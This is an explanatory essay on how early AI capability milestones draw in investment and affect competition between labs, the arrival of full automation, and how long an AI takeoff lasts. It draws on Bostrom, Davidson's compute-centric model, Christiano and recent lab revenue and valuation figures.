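# How early AI milestones affect funding, competition and takeoff speed

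## What the question is and the terms it needs

Companies and governments improve artificial intelligence (AI) by spending money on chips, electricity and researchers' salaries. How much they spend depends on the return they expect, which can change quickly when one developer's system does something no system had done before. Such an event is a *milestone*. If it attracts funding or alarms competitors into working faster, it changes the timing and pace of later advances. The question is how large this effect is, and when milestones slow progress instead.

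An early AI milestone first changes what people believe. Suppose a company shows a model that can do a competent programmer's week of work unaided. Investors who had thought such a system was ten years away now put money into the company, its competitors and the makers of its chips. Competitors respond because they can raise money too, and because they fear that customers who switch to the leader may not come back. A government may respond out of fear alone. The extra chips and researchers then change how fast the next models improve, and if they improve faster, the next milestone comes sooner. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides about one model of AI progress, describes the investors' part of this as a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, automation has economic impact, the impact brings investment, and investment makes better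 AI. A milestone can also have the opposite effect, because a developer alarmed by its own result may decide to slow down.

Secrecy, leaks and the capture of returns alter every step. Investors and rivals don't react to a milestone they don't know about, so a company that hides one protects its position but gives up the investment that an announcement would have brought. A leak gives rivals something the leader paid for and shortens the time the leader stays ahead. *Capture of returns* means the share of a technology's total value that its developer keeps as profit, and it limits what a milestone is worth to an investor. Developers can set that share low on purpose. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* described a cap on what the company's shareholders could earn, meant to weaken the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit.

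### Labs, milestones and leads

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In October 2026 that means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta and xAI close enough to count. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba follow them, and publish many of their models for anyone to download. A milestone can be a model passing a test on which earlier models did no better than chance, finishing a kind of job that used to need a person, settling an open problem in mathematics, or taking over part of the lab's own research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a clear example. In early 2023 the best models did little better than random guessing on hard science questions, and two years later they outscored experts with doctorates. An event is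 a milestone only for people whose beliefs it changes, so a two-point gain on a test everyone expected the model to pass doesn't count, and a breakthrough nobody outside the lab has heard of is so far a milestone only for its staff.

A *lead* is the number of months a rival needs to reach the capability a developer already has. For example, the United States had a 49-month lead over the Soviet Union in testing an atomic bomb. Because a lead is measured in time, the same lead means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

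*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. A thief who copies them gets the finished model without paying for the training, and the victim's lead shrinks to the time the thief needs to find enough computers.

### Races, equilibria and hazards

A *race* is a contest in which finishing first is worth more than finishing second, so each side's speed depends on the other's. Two firms seeking the same patent are in a race, unlike most pairs of bakeries on different streets.

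Economists analyse races by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, two labs might each choose a fast or a careful schedule. If both are careful, each gains 3. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one gains 4 and the careful one gains 0. If both are fast, each gains 1. The only equilibrium is for both to be fast, because each lab gains more by being fast whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used this concept to model AI development, with teams that gain speed by skimping on safety.

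A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent each month, the chance of getting through twelve months without one is 0.99¹², or about 0.886, so the chance of disaster within the year is about 11 percent. It is slightly less than 12 percent because a later month can bring the first disaster only if the earlier months passed without one. Successes have hazard rates too, so a model can compare a lab's chance of a breakthrough with its chance of an accident over the same period.

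### Takeoff, and the difference between sooner and faster

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it or more. A fast takeoff is a short one. Tom Davidson's 2023 study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff from when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could do 100 percent. If AI reached those thresholds in January 2030 and January 2033, the takeoff would have lasted three years. Both thresholds refer to what AI could do, which hospitals and law firms may take years to adopt. The slides on the compute-centric perspective therefore distinguish a capabilities takeoff from an impact takeoff, which refers to how fast AI's effect on the world grows.

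Money affects takeoff largely through *effective compute*, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A lab that doubles its computation and finds a method that needs half as much has quadrupled its effective compute. Forethought estimated in a 2025 paper that training computation was growing by a factor of about 4.5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3, so effective compute was growing more than tenfold a year. It also estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had between 100,000 and a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, released about four years earlier. Investors can buy computation directly, but money buys better algorithms less reliably because they take researchers, experiments and some luck.

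Whether a milestone makes advanced AI arrive sooner is a separate question from whether it shortens the takeoff itself, though writers often confuse the two. The dates in this table are invented to show how much the answers can differ.

| Case | AI can do 20% of tasks | AI can do 100% of tasks | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No milestone | 2032 | 2036 | 4 years |
| Money speeds up the years before takeoff only | 2030 | 2034 | 4 years |
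| Money comes only once takeoff has begun | 2032 | 2034 | 2 years |
| Early money uses up chips that would otherwise have poured in late | 2029 | 2034 | 5 years |

In every case with a milestone, full automation arrives two years early. The takeoff stays the same length in one case, halves in another and grows by a year in the last, so a forecast needs to give both the arrival date and the takeoff length. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which documents Davidson's model, reports them separately, with a median arrival date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. Those numbers are old, and the date especially deserves little weight now.

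The last row of the table depends on the idea of an *overhang*, meaning resources such as chips or money that could go into AI quickly but have not yet done so. In a 2023 essay, reposted as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive called short timelines with a slow takeoff the "safest quadrant" of the four combinations, partly because an early start leaves a smaller overhang of computing power to release all at once. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) expects the opposite pairing, with a slower takeoff if AI arrives later, for two reasons. If each increment of intelligence is difficult or expensive to gain, takeoff will start late and proceed slowly. Also, the fast feedback loops that could drive AI forward, such as AI improving its own software, will probably be automated before the slow ones, such as building more chip factories.

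These positions conflict less than they seem to. Forethought mostly describes what a late date would reveal about how hard the technology is, while Altman takes the difficulty as given and considers what happens if people push earlier. A milestone that brings in money is such a push, so the correlation Forethought describes does not settle how the money will affect takeoff speed. Altman's argument does not settle it either, because early spending also pays for new chip factories, which keep adding to supply when the takeoff comes.

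The length of takeoff matters apart from when it starts. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. Forethought argues that it gives institutions more warning before they need a solution in place and makes them more likely to have trustworthy AI systems to help them find one. A milestone that brought full automation forward by two years would leave people with less time to prepare, and if those two years came out of the takeoff, they would lose time in which they could have studied the most capable systems directly.

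### Where the question comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that greatly outperform the best human minds. Its chapter on the kinetics of an intelligence explosion asks how quickly a system would go from human level to far beyond it, and writes the speed as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

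*Optimization power* is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. *Recalcitrance* is the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom divides the effort into contributions from the AI itself, its project and the rest of the world, and he expects the total to rise as the goal gets closer. A project that looks promising attracts investment, which increases the project's contribution. If its results are public, the world's contribution also increases as other powers try to compete. Bostrom writes that at this stage "humans try harder to improve a machine intelligence that is showing spectacular promise"; later the machine supplies most of the effort itself. His account already includes most of the steps from a milestone to faster progress, including how they depend on secrecy. But his takeoff begins at human level, roughly where Davidson's ends, so estimates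 of how long one lasts don't apply to the other.

An example in the book shows how rising effort speeds up capability growth. Outside effort is constant, recalcitrance is inversely proportional to capability, and capability at first doubles every 18 months. Once the AI contributes as much as everyone else together, total effort has doubled and is still rising, so the next doubling of capability takes 7.5 months. Funding from a milestone would add to outside effort earlier. If outside effort doubled before the AI contributed anything, each doubling of capability would take 9 months instead of 18.

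That result assumes that doubling funding doubles useful effort, and the evidence for this was thin in 2014. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online group reading the book that year, compared public funding for renewable energy in rich countries with several measures of technical progress. Funding rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but the progress curves showed surprisingly little relation to it, and some were almost straight. A commenter replied that increased funding did have the expected effect in genome sequencing. Both comparisons were brief, and a decade's lag between grants and results could hide a real effect in the energy data. Still, the energy comparison is a reason for caution about inferring the speed of progress from the size of a budget.

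A participant in the discussion under the post also questioned the overhang. Bostrom had suggested that a system reaching human level might improve suddenly by reading the internet or by buying far more hardware. The participant asked why a project would not have made such easy improvements earlier. For text, at least, later practice supports the objection, since developers now train their models on human writing from the start.

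The book's next chapter is about whether the front-runner stays ahead. Its central term is *decisive strategic advantage*, which Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, describes as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several warheads, and found that the second superpower trailed the first by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Whether gaps like these are decisive depends on the speed of takeoff. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. If a rival starts six months later, its AI begins to drive most of its own improvement in month 15, but the leader has had superintelligence since month 12, which makes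 the six-month lead overwhelming.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a reply to Grace's post, thought this outcome unlikely because new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it normally sells or leases its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same ratio, a team with a hundred billion would need a hundredfold gain. Investment that follows a milestone therefore reduces the productivity gain the leader needs, unless enough of the money goes to its rivals.

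## How a new capability draws in investment

A milestone brings in money when it changes the result of a short calculation. An investor funds a project if

probability of success × captured value > cost

where captured value is what the project's backers would keep if it worked. Take a project that costs $10 billion and would be worth $200 billion to its backers. The break-even probability is 10 ÷ 200, or 5 percent. An investor who puts the chance of success at 3 percent expects to get back $6 billion and refuses. Then a lab shows a new capability, and the investor's estimate rises to 10 percent. The expected return is now $20 billion and the investor pays, although the project itself is the same as before. A milestone that moved the estimate from 1 to 4 percent would be a bigger surprise in proportion, but it would bring in nothing from this investor.

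Because investors disagree about a project's chance of success, a milestone usually persuades some of them to fund it and leaves the others' decisions unchanged. Suppose the break-even probability is 5 percent and a hundred investors hold estimates spread evenly between 0 and 10 percent. Half of them would already fund the project, and a milestone that adds two points to every estimate would bring in another twenty. The size of the backers' gain matters as much as the probability. If competition cut that gain to $100 billion, the break-even probability would double to 10 percent.

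A company with an existing business to protect can justify investing at worse odds. If the company would also lose $200 billion of that business without its own version of the technology, success makes a difference of $400 billion, and the break-even probability falls to 2.5 percent. Silicon Canals quotes Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, as saying that the risk of investing too little is far greater than the risk of investing too much. It points out that when every competitor thinks this way, total spending grows before anyone has shown that the demand exists.

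### Signals, sales and suppliers

The calculation above describes the signal to investors, which works before the new model has earned anything. A milestone also brings in money through sales. OpenAI reached $1 billion in revenue within a year of launching ChatGPT, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026). Nine months after its release, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion. A lab can spend this money without giving up shares. Sales are also better evidence than a demonstration, because customers have paid for the product and come back.

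A new capability also attracts suppliers and staff. Chip makers and cloud companies invest in the labs that buy from them. In OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, and OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's own chips. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26 billion of stock privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

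Suppliers can accept worse odds than other investors. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on the chip maker's products, which cost half their price to make, the chip maker recovers $5 billion even if the lab fails. Its break-even probability in the example then drops from 5 to 2.5 percent. The lab still gets the chips, but some of the investment is in effect a discount on them, so such deals make a funding round look like stronger evidence of investors' confidence than it is.

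A milestone that raises the value of a lab's shares lets it offer more to recruits without spending cash. OpenAI paid employees $2.6 billion in shares in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

### Revenue and valuations since 2023

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because the company had to publish a prospectus before listing. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives its reported revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined as $5.0 billion. Nearly all of that came in 2025, if the leaked figure of $4.6 billion for that year is right. Anthropic then reported $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 alone, and third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion.

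OpenAI's figures are less reliable. It reported $13.1 billion in revenue for 2025. In September 2026 unnamed sources put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) near $70 billion, but the true number was about $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Investors had taken an August figure of $40 billion and added the 70 percent growth OpenAI had told them about, without noticing that OpenAI and Anthropic annualise their revenue differently. Later reports put third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion, up roughly 50 percent on the second quarter, while Friar said on television that the business had grown 70 percent, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026). She may have meant a different measure.

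Valuations come mostly from funding rounds. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in mid-2025, when investors offered five times the money it sought, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Raises New Funding to Hit $300 Billion Valuation*. In November 2026 it closed the first $11 billion of a new round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), said the company had first wanted at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. Friar has confirmed the $1.25 trillion valuation.

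The table shows each valuation divided by annualized revenue, which is quarterly revenue times four for Anthropic and monthly revenue times twelve for OpenAI in March 2026.

| Date | Company | Annual rate of revenue | Valuation | Valuation ÷ revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI | $13 billion | $300 billion | 23 | Press reports |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $24 billion | $852 billion | 36 | Company |
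| May 2026 | Anthropic | $46 billion | $965 billion | 21 | Revenue: prospectus. Valuation: press report |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $50 billion | $1,250 billion | 25 | Revenue: press report. Valuation: unnamed sources, then company |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $68 billion | $1,500 billion | 22 | Prospectus and offer price, counting all shares promised to staff and lenders |

Between mid-2025 and November 2026, OpenAI's valuation rose by a factor of 4.2 and its revenue by a factor of 3.8. Growth in sales accounts for most of the increase in valuation, since investors were paying about the same price per dollar of sales at the end as at the beginning. The signal from new capabilities matters more to how high that price is. Investors would not pay more than twenty times a year's revenue for a company with OpenAI's losses unless they expected much better models and many more customers.

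Revenue has also risen alongside capability. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year. It also estimated that the length of software task AI models can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR, was doubling every four months. That is eightfold growth a year, only slightly slower than revenue. This is weak evidence of a link, because any two quantities that grow quickly over the same period will look related, and the two growth rates have since become less similar. Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of 2.4 from the first to the second quarter of 2026 and by 1.47 from the second to the third, and the latter is equivalent to less than fivefold growth a year.

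### What the largest companies spend

Four companies spend most of the money that goes into chips and buildings. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $251 billion on capital investment in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to calculations from the companies' results in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their spending plans for 2026 grew during the year and then levelled off. Where a company gave a range, the table measures changes from the midpoint. Microsoft's January figure was an estimate of at least $140 billion, so its increase may be smaller than shown.

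| Company | Plan for 2026, as of October | Change from January to July | Change from July to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | up $20 billion | none |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | up $20 billion | none |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | up $12.5 billion | up $2.5 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | up $35 billion at most | down $5 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion | up $87.5 billion at most | down $2.5 billion |

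These totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud services. The research firm CreditSights estimated that about 75 percent of such spending in 2026 would go to AI. For 2027, the companies have so far given no figures, only phrases such as "increase significantly". Based on these, Fitzgerald expects combined spending of a trillion dollars unless the industry deliberately slows down.

The hyperscalers do not appear to have increased their capital spending in the first few months after ChatGPT's release. Voronoi's figures, which include Oracle, show annual spending rising from $162 billion in 2022 to $448 billion in 2025, with $141 billion in the last quarter of 2025. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts growth since March 2023 at about 70 percent a year. If spending quadrupled to reach $141 billion a quarter, it started at about $35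 billion, less than the 2022 quarterly average of about $40 billion. This comparison assumes that the two sources count leased equipment in roughly the same way.

### Whether the leader or the whole field gets the money

When a lab reaches a milestone, investors learn that the technology works, so they think every lab is more likely to succeed. They also learn who is ahead, which may lower what they expect the other labs to earn if they succeed. Those labs gain funding if the first effect is larger.

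UCLA Anderson Review reported that after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's shares gained 150 percent and Meta's 142 percent, and that Alphabet's also rose, although investors had at first thought it a likely loser. In 2026 Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion, and in October DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion. Bad news about one company can also lower the share prices of others. Shares of Nvidia, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave fell when investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion rather than $70 billion.

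By late 2026 investors were more selective. OpenAI cut its fundraising target to between $15 billion and $20 billion in the same month that Anthropic raised $107.3 billion, including the suppliers' private purchase. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic had the larger revenue by then, so investors seem to have favored the leader. Over the whole year, the two companies raised about the same amount if Anthropic's May round is excluded. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, and its November round had reached $15 billion according to CNBC's unnamed sources, for a total of $137 billion. Anthropic's public offering and the $30 billion it raised early in the year add up to about the same.

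Cross-ownership makes the question even harder to answer. Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion, while Amazon is also one of OpenAI's largest backers and Google builds competing models. Anthropic has committed to spend about $114.5 billion with Google's cloud business by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon's by 2036, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Anthropic's investors are therefore also paying for data centres owned by Google, one of its main rivals.

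Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than funding. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But Epoch AI also estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so a forecaster who treats all capital spending as money for the leading labs will overestimate its effect.

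### Separating cause from coincidence

Synergy Research analyst John Dinsdale, quoted by CIO Dive, dates the surge in data-centre spending to ChatGPT's launch. The timing is consistent with the launch causing the surge, but many other things changed in those years. Event studies give better evidence of cause because they measure share prices in the days around a surprise, when little else should have changed.

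In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) studied how the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 affected the value of companies. They had an OpenAI model judge 19,265 work tasks by whether a tool like ChatGPT, or software built on it, could at least halve the time a worker needs without lowering quality. They then used millions of online employee profiles to find which occupations each listed American company employs, and so how much of its work the technology could affect. Finally, they compared the fifth of companies whose workforces were most exposed with the fifth whose workforces were least exposed.

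Over the two weeks after the release, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by more than 0.4 percentage points a day. By the end of March 2023 the gap had grown to over 9 percent. In a revised version of the paper by Eisfeldt and colleagues, buying the exposed companies and betting against the others returned 5 percent over the two weeks. The pattern also held among companies in the same industry, so a general rise in technology shares cannot explain all of it. Finance and transport shares fell overall, and within real estate the more exposed companies did worse, perhaps because investors expected newcomers to displace them.

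This is good evidence that a milestone can change what investors think AI is worth. It is only indirect evidence about funding for AI labs, because the companies in the study would mostly be buyers of AI, and OpenAI had no listed share price to measure. Later results help to show where investors thought the value would come from. According to the summary in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"* (Dessaint, 2025), exposed companies went on to earn more, apparently without selling more, and advertised fewer jobs. This suggests that they saved on labour, and a lab could hope to charge for some of those savings.

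The study also relies on a single event. Thousands of companies reacted to the same fortnight of news, so any other news that favoured firms with many office workers would have produced a similar gap. The same problem affects an estimate for Italy, which banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. *Boardwalk Empire* (2024) finds that Italian shares then lost 1.3 percent against similar European companies within three days and 1.8 percent within five. A ban on one chatbot seems unlikely to cause so large a loss across a whole stock market, and other Italian news probably explains part of it.

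Later models are harder to study through share prices, which respond only to the part of an announcement that investors did not expect. Since 2023, investors have expected a better model every few months, so a small reaction to a release could mean either that the model does not matter or that share prices already reflected it.

### What slows or reverses the flow

The $10 billion example leaves out investors' option to buy information before deciding. Suppose a $1 billion trial would show for certain whether the project will work. An investor who gives the project a 3 percent chance would refuse to fund it without a trial but should pay for the trial, because a 3 percent chance of a $190 billion profit is worth $5.7 billion. Investors who are unsure will therefore fund a project in steps and pay for the next step only after the last one produces a milestone.

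Epoch AI expects AI investment to grow in steps, perhaps tenfold each, because a thousandfold increase would be ruinous if the returns fell short. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Larger steps also take longer. By Epoch's estimates, a lab can rent $30 million of computing power almost at once, but needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion of chips. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. Computing investments of around $300 billion would require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to the time investors must wait to see whether the last step paid off. On past trends, a lab would have a trillion-dollar stock of computing power around 2030, but Epoch's adjustment for these delays moves the date to about 2035.

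Epoch's essay also gives reasons why the delay could be shorter. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, governments could push projects through, and better tests might let investors judge a model's economic value before anyone deploys it. Spending has not slowed so far, and the four largest companies plan to spend about 75 percent more in 2026 than they did in 2025. That is only a partial test, because companies pay for equipment before they can use it. Microsoft's $5 billion cut in October came from late deliveries by outside suppliers of computing capacity, the sort of delay Epoch describes.

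Valuations may also be wrong. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion in October 2026 and at $1.5 trillion a week later, after the company had shown them some of its finances. The research firm New Constructs valued it at $150 billion. Both were judging the same models, so the tenfold disagreement has to come from how much they expect customers to pay and how much of that Anthropic will keep. If New Constructs is closer to the truth, the milestones of 2025 and 2026 drew in far more money than they justified.

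The largest companies are under similar pressure. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) describes how Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day in late October, after it reported slower advertising growth but kept its spending plans. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left over after investment, was $62 billion for the year to September, down 70 percent from a year before. They now rely more on borrowing, so interest rates affect the cost of each project. According to S&P Global (2026), investment cycles turn when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. In the example at the start, if the total cost rose from $10 billion to $12 billion, the break-even probability would rise from 5 to 6 percent.

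Funders' belief in AI has fallen back below the threshold for investment before, in periods that researchers call AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI researchers had not delivered what they promised, and the government cut most of its support. The American military also reduced its funding that decade. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists, but stopped when these proved expensive to maintain.

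A funder in the 1970s could decline to renew a grant, but today's labs and cloud companies have signed contracts years ahead. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than its current annual rate of revenue. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could keep paying for a while if investors lost interest. After that, its suppliers would have to find other customers for the chips or absorb the loss.

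## How extra money changes the speed of takeoff

In Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, how long takeoff lasts depends on the distance to be covered and the speed of covering it. The distance is the factor by which effective compute must grow to get from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, though he finds values as low as 10 and as high as 100 million plausible.

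The evidence for that number is weak. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make the number 90,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in people and animals suggest only about 100. But those comparisons put intelligence on a single scale, and AI can far outdo people at some tasks while failing at others, so it might do a fifth of the world's cognitive work long before it can do the rest.

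At a steady rate of growth, the length of takeoff in years is the logarithm of the gap in effective compute divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes log 10,000 ÷ log 5, or 5.7 years. If it grows a hundredfold a year, the same gap takes 2 years. In a summary of his findings, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects growth of more than fivefold a year during takeoff and thinks hundredfold growth is possible.

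Money enters through the speed. The model uses two equations:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

growth in effective compute = growth in software + growth in computation per dollar + growth in spending

The growth rates add because the quantities are multiplied together. Spending on the largest run is in turn the world's spending on computation times the share that goes to that run.

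### What changes when investors wake up

In Davidson's model, investors "wake up" when AI could readily do about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, which he equates with adding $3 trillion a year to the world economy. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from using AI for the task and could make the necessary changes within a year. He does not model how investors find out. Sales and impressive demonstrations both count towards the wake-up, which happens all at once and changes the growth rate of every input.

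| Input | Growth after the wake-up | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chip research | 17% a year | Each doubling of all research so far gives about 5 doublings of computation per dollar |
| Software research | 25% a year | Each doubling of all research so far gives about 1.25 doublings of software quality |
| World spending on computation | 22% a year | Raises effective compute in proportion |
| Share going to the largest training run | Triples each year, up to a limit | Raises effective compute in proportion |

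The first two inputs make less difference than their growth rates suggest. Software research already grows at 20 percent a year before the wake-up, so the extra money raises the growth of software only from about 25 to 31 percent. Growth in chip research rises much more, from about 4 to 17 percent a year, but progress depends on the total of all past research, which takes about eight years to reach even 10 percent annual growth. By then the takeoff may be over.

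Extra money has most of its immediate effect by raising the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run, which a lab can do quickly because the chips already exist. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 it could grow only by a further factor of 10 to 100. Effective compute grows about fivefold a year while the share is rising, and about 2.5-fold a year once the share reaches its limit. If takeoff requires 10,000 times more effective compute and the rising share supplies a factor of 10, everything else has to supply a factor of 1,000, and takeoff lasts about eight years.

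Davidson also gives reasons money might produce progress more slowly than this. New researchers may need years before they can contribute at the frontier, especially in chip design. Twice as many researchers produce less than twice the progress, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others.

### What AI adds to its own development

The eight-year estimate assumes that people use AI only for demonstrations. In the full model, AI also does part of the research. If it takes over a fraction x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − x). Even with unlimited AI workers on the automated tasks, the tasks that still need people limit output. Davidson's guess about the strength of that bottleneck puts the maximum factor at 1 ÷ (1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks would therefore multiply research output by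 between 2 and 8, and automating a fifth would multiply it by between 1.25 and about 2.

This gain multiplies the gain from investment. If investors double the inputs to chip research and AI doubles what those inputs achieve, the effective input is four times as large. With Davidson's best-guess values, a detailed version of the model gives a takeoff of about 12 years without automation and about 5 years with it. When he ran the model many times with values drawn from ranges he considered plausible, the median takeoff was about 3 years.

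Davidson's own probabilities allow for things the model leaves out, such as sudden breakthroughs and delays in deploying AI. He calls these probabilities "not robust", and they are conditional on full automation arriving by 2100.

| Takeoff lasts less than | Main estimate | If full automation needs 100,000 times less computation | Counting AI research tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
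| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Takeoffs are slower in the last column because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks, it will already have sped up the research behind the next models. Takeoffs are faster in the middle column partly because AI that is easy to develop would arrive while the largest training run still used a small share of the world's chips.

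### Why early money can lengthen a takeoff

That unused share of chips is an overhang, and a milestone that attracts money early uses up some of it. Suppose the gap in effective compute is a factor of 10,000, and better algorithms and cheaper chips multiply effective compute by 5 each year. If spending can still rise a hundredfold during takeoff, algorithms and chips must provide the other factor of 100, which takes 2.9 years (log 100 ÷ log 5). If earlier investment has left room for only a tenfold rise, they must provide a factor of 1,000, and takeoff lasts 4.3 years.

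The same early money makes takeoff begin sooner, which can make it last longer. Suppose that without a milestone, AI passes the 20 percent mark in January 2032 and full automation follows 2.9 years later, in November 2034. If investors respond to a milestone by spending ten times as much in advance, AI passes the 20 percent mark 1.4 years earlier, in the summer of 2030. Full automation still arrives in November 2034, so takeoff lasts 4.3 years.

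Early money brings full automation forward only if it raises the limit on spending or makes algorithms and chips improve faster. In the second example, if the extra funding raised the yearly contribution of algorithms and chips from fivefold to sixfold once takeoff began, full automation would come about five months sooner. New chip factories would also help by raising the limit on spending.

The hundredfold example assumes companies can spend the money in time. They would have to increase spending fivefold every year, but the rates in Davidson's model allow only about 3.8-fold. At that pace the takeoff lasts 3.1 years, so early investment adds 1.2 years instead of 1.4.

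*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* estimates how much of the growth in effective compute comes from money. The slides give growth in powers of ten, converted here to yearly factors.

| Source of growth | Decade before the slides | During takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Cheaper computation | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Better algorithms | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| All three multiplied | 10 | 20 |

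On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for half of the growth before takeoff but less than a quarter during it, because budgets and chip supplies reach their limits while AI speeds up research. If that is right, money affects when takeoff begins more than how fast it goes.

Some overhang remains inside the labs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. A lab with that split could make its final runs up to ten times larger without buying more chips, but it would have to stop experimenting, which would slow the search for better algorithms.

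### Gradual growth or a sudden jump

The overhang left when takeoff begins depends on how useful AI becomes beforehand. Paul Christiano expects it to become very useful. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means about 19 percent growth a year, compared with about 3 percent now. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, although it could still transform the world within a few years. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

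He argues that people can build a worse version of a technology before they can build a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of fully capable AI would have almost as much impact. Investors would then see large returns years before AI could do everything, and would have put much of their available money into it by the time growth became explosive.

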